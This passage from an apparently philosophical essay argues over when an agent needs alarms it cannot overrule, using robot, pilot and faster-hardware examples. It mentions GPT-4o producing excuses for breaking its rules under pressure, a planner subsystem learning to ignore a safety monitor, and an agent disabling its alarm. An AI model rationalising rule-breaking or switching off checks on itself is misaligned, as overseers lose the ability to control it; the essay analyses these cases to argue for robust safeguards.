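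A useful alarm needs enough priority to interrupt what an agent is doing, but the agent can then decide to ignore it. For example, a cook who hears a smoke detector during dinner can get up, see burnt toast and sit down again. To defend control precedence as a requirement, we need to explain why an agent should have to act on an alarm even after deciding that it can be ignored.

A shortage of time is not a reason to make an agent unable to overrule its alarm. The agent can follow the alarm by default when there is no time to check it, and check it when there is time.

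A better reason for an alarm that the agent can't overrule is that the agent may judge its own alarms poorly. Suppose 20% of a robot's alarms are true. The robot loses 10 units of work when it obeys a false alarm, and the equivalent of 1,000 when it ignores a true one, because its motor burns out. If it always obeys, it loses 0.8 × 10 = 8 units per alarm on average. A second robot, which can overrule its alarms, recognizes every false one but also dismisses a proportion b of the true ones, so it loses 0.2 × 1,000 × b = 200b per alarm. The second robot does better only if b is below 4%. If a burnt-out motor is a loss of 50 instead of 1,000, it does better as long as b is below 80%. An alarm that the agent can't overrule is therefore worth having when the possible harm is great and the agent tends to dismiss true alarms.

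Agents can explain warnings away. Brand's patients switched off the signals that protected their hands, and GPT-4o produced fluent excuses for breaking its rules under pressure. In both cases, the process aimed at finishing the job also decided whether there was good reason to stop.

#### Competing subsystems

The problem is worse if different parts of an agent have different aims. Suppose one part of a robot plans deliveries and learns from how many it completes, while another monitors the motor's temperature. If the planner can decide how much weight to give the monitor, it may learn that ignoring the monitor leads to more deliveries, at least until the motor fails. A rule that gives the monitor control above a certain temperature would prevent this.

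The monitors could also cause trouble if each one learned to report whatever got it attention. They would all learn to report emergencies, and their reports would be useless for setting priorities. A designer would have to limit how often each monitor could take control. Human brains had no designer to set such limits, so control precedence may be partly a by-product of competition between systems in the brain, though this is speculation.

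Conflicts between an agent's parts do not depend on how much computing power it has. Even a very fast agent might have good reason to make its alarms impossible to ignore if its parts compete. A slow agent with a single set of goals and unbiased estimates would have little reason to do so. Limited computation matters indirectly, because an agent that reasons hastily will probably make more mistakes about which alarms to dismiss.

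#### An agent that can switch the alarm off

Making an alarm impossible to ignore achieves little if the agent can disconnect it. An agent that aimed to stop the alarm could do so more easily by cutting a wire than by leaving a burning building, much as some people drink to escape a worry.

The agent should therefore care about what the alarm protects, not about keeping the alarm quiet. Homeowners who don't want to die in a fire have a good reason to leave the battery in the smoke detector, even though they could remove it. A robot with the right goals would likewise want its alarm to keep working. A lock that stops the agent from disabling the alarm is most useful when the agent has the wrong goals or might reason badly later.

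Other people may also want some of a robot's motives to be hard to overrule. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* suggests that robots could have states that play the role of guilt or fear in making them keep their commitments, without having real emotions. If a robot has promised to wait for a child at the school gate, the parents want it to stay even if it finds an argument for leaving. This is a good reason to give a robot such a motive, but it comes from the need for trust rather than from a lack of time.

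#### False alarms

Alarms that a robot must always obey become harmful when a sensor breaks. If the temperature sensor sticks at its maximum, every alarm it triggers is false, and the robot will stop making deliveries. It needs to be able to detect the fault and act on that knowledge. People with a spider phobia have a similar problem, because they may know that a spider is harmless and still be unable to stay in the room with it.

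Two of the sources that defend emotion count the ability to overrule it as an advantage. Alvarado and colleagues say that overriding automatic responses gives people a wider range of behaviour. Gros uses this ability to explain why people consciously feel their emotions. He imagines a "zombie" that is unaware of its own drives and so could not stop itself from going for food when it was hungry. On his view, feelings evolved because they let people control their emotions. This is a difficulty for the view that an agent needs emotions because they are hard to control.

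A designer could make the alarm stop the robot immediately and let it continue only if a second thermometer showed a normal temperature. The robot could then resume after evidence of a broken sensor, but not merely because the planner rated the delivery as important. Such an alarm would be enough for most limited agents, and it is more selective than human fear, which often resists good evidence as much as bad arguments.

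### The calm pilot

Suppose a pilot's only engine fails soon after take-off, and she has less than a minute to land. She lowers the nose to keep up speed, chooses a field and lands. Her pulse hardly changes, and afterwards she says she was too busy to be afraid. Her brain is as limited as anyone's, yet she acts in time without any obvious emotion.

A defender of emotion might extend Vaidya's account of anger to fear and say that she was afraid without feeling it, because she judged that she was in danger and acted on that judgement. But then fear is just recognizing danger and responding to it, and nobody denies that an agent needs to do that.

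A better objection is that training had already prepared her response. Simon would have expected this, since he thought practice makes responses less emotional. Suppose instead that the cabin fills with a strange smell, the instruments contradict one another, and she has no drill for this. Alarm might now help by making her drop the conversation with her passenger and look for the cause. This is a much better case for emotion because it calls for a general response to trouble that nobody has classified. However, instructors can also teach a general response, such as keeping the aircraft under control and landing as soon as possible if anything seems seriously wrong. The pilot's calm shows that prepared people can act in time without obvious emotion, but it doesn't show how well unprepared people would manage without emotion.

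### The same agent on faster hardware

On the original hardware, the planner's plan was worth 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) points after t minutes of thought. On hardware a thousand times faster, it is worth 100(1 − e^(−100t)). If each minute of thought subtracts 2 points, the best stopping time falls from 16.1 minutes to 5.1 seconds. If the penalty rises to 5 points a minute and the planner fails to notice, it loses only about 0.016 points, compared with 15.8 on the old hardware. Although its goals and deadlines are the same, the faster agent has almost no use for an interrupt on this problem.

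An emotion tuned to one brain can also be harmful in a faster one with the same goals. Suppose the slow planner had a fearful tendency to act at once whenever the price reached 5. It would get nothing instead of a possible 15.3 points, which is a modest loss. On the fast hardware, the same tendency would give up 99.6 points to save less than five seconds.

Some problems would remain hard even for a much faster agent. If each extra day of a forecast doubles the computing it needs, a thousandfold increase in speed extends the forecast by only about ten days. Gros also notes that rivals may improve together, so that each has to keep improving just to hold its position. If two trading programs both become a thousand times faster, each still has to act before the other. For problems like these, the faster agent still needs ways to set priorities with little computation, but the right ones will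 depend on its speed and its rivals.

### An agent with unlimited computation

Finally, suppose an agent can instantly work out everything that follows from what it knows. Thinking never delays its actions, so it has no reason to stop thinking early. It doesn't need an attention filter, because considering another goal doesn't slow the rest of its thinking. New information, such as the sound of an explosion next door, could still change its plans, but there would be no unfinished thought to interrupt.

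An agent that could think instantly would still have urgent goals. Its train would still leave at five, and with one body it could not catch two trains at once. It would have to choose between them, but it could do this by calculating the consequences in full. An agent needs a way of controlling its thinking that takes little computation only because its computation is limited.

Gros's claim that an agent without emotion would have no goals is harder to dismiss this way. An agent with unlimited computation could predict exactly what would happen if it missed the train, but it would still need to value something for that to matter. Since limited and unlimited agents both have this need, it can't show that limited agents have a special need for emotion. A designer could give either agent a goal, such as reaching the next town by six, without making it afraid of being late.
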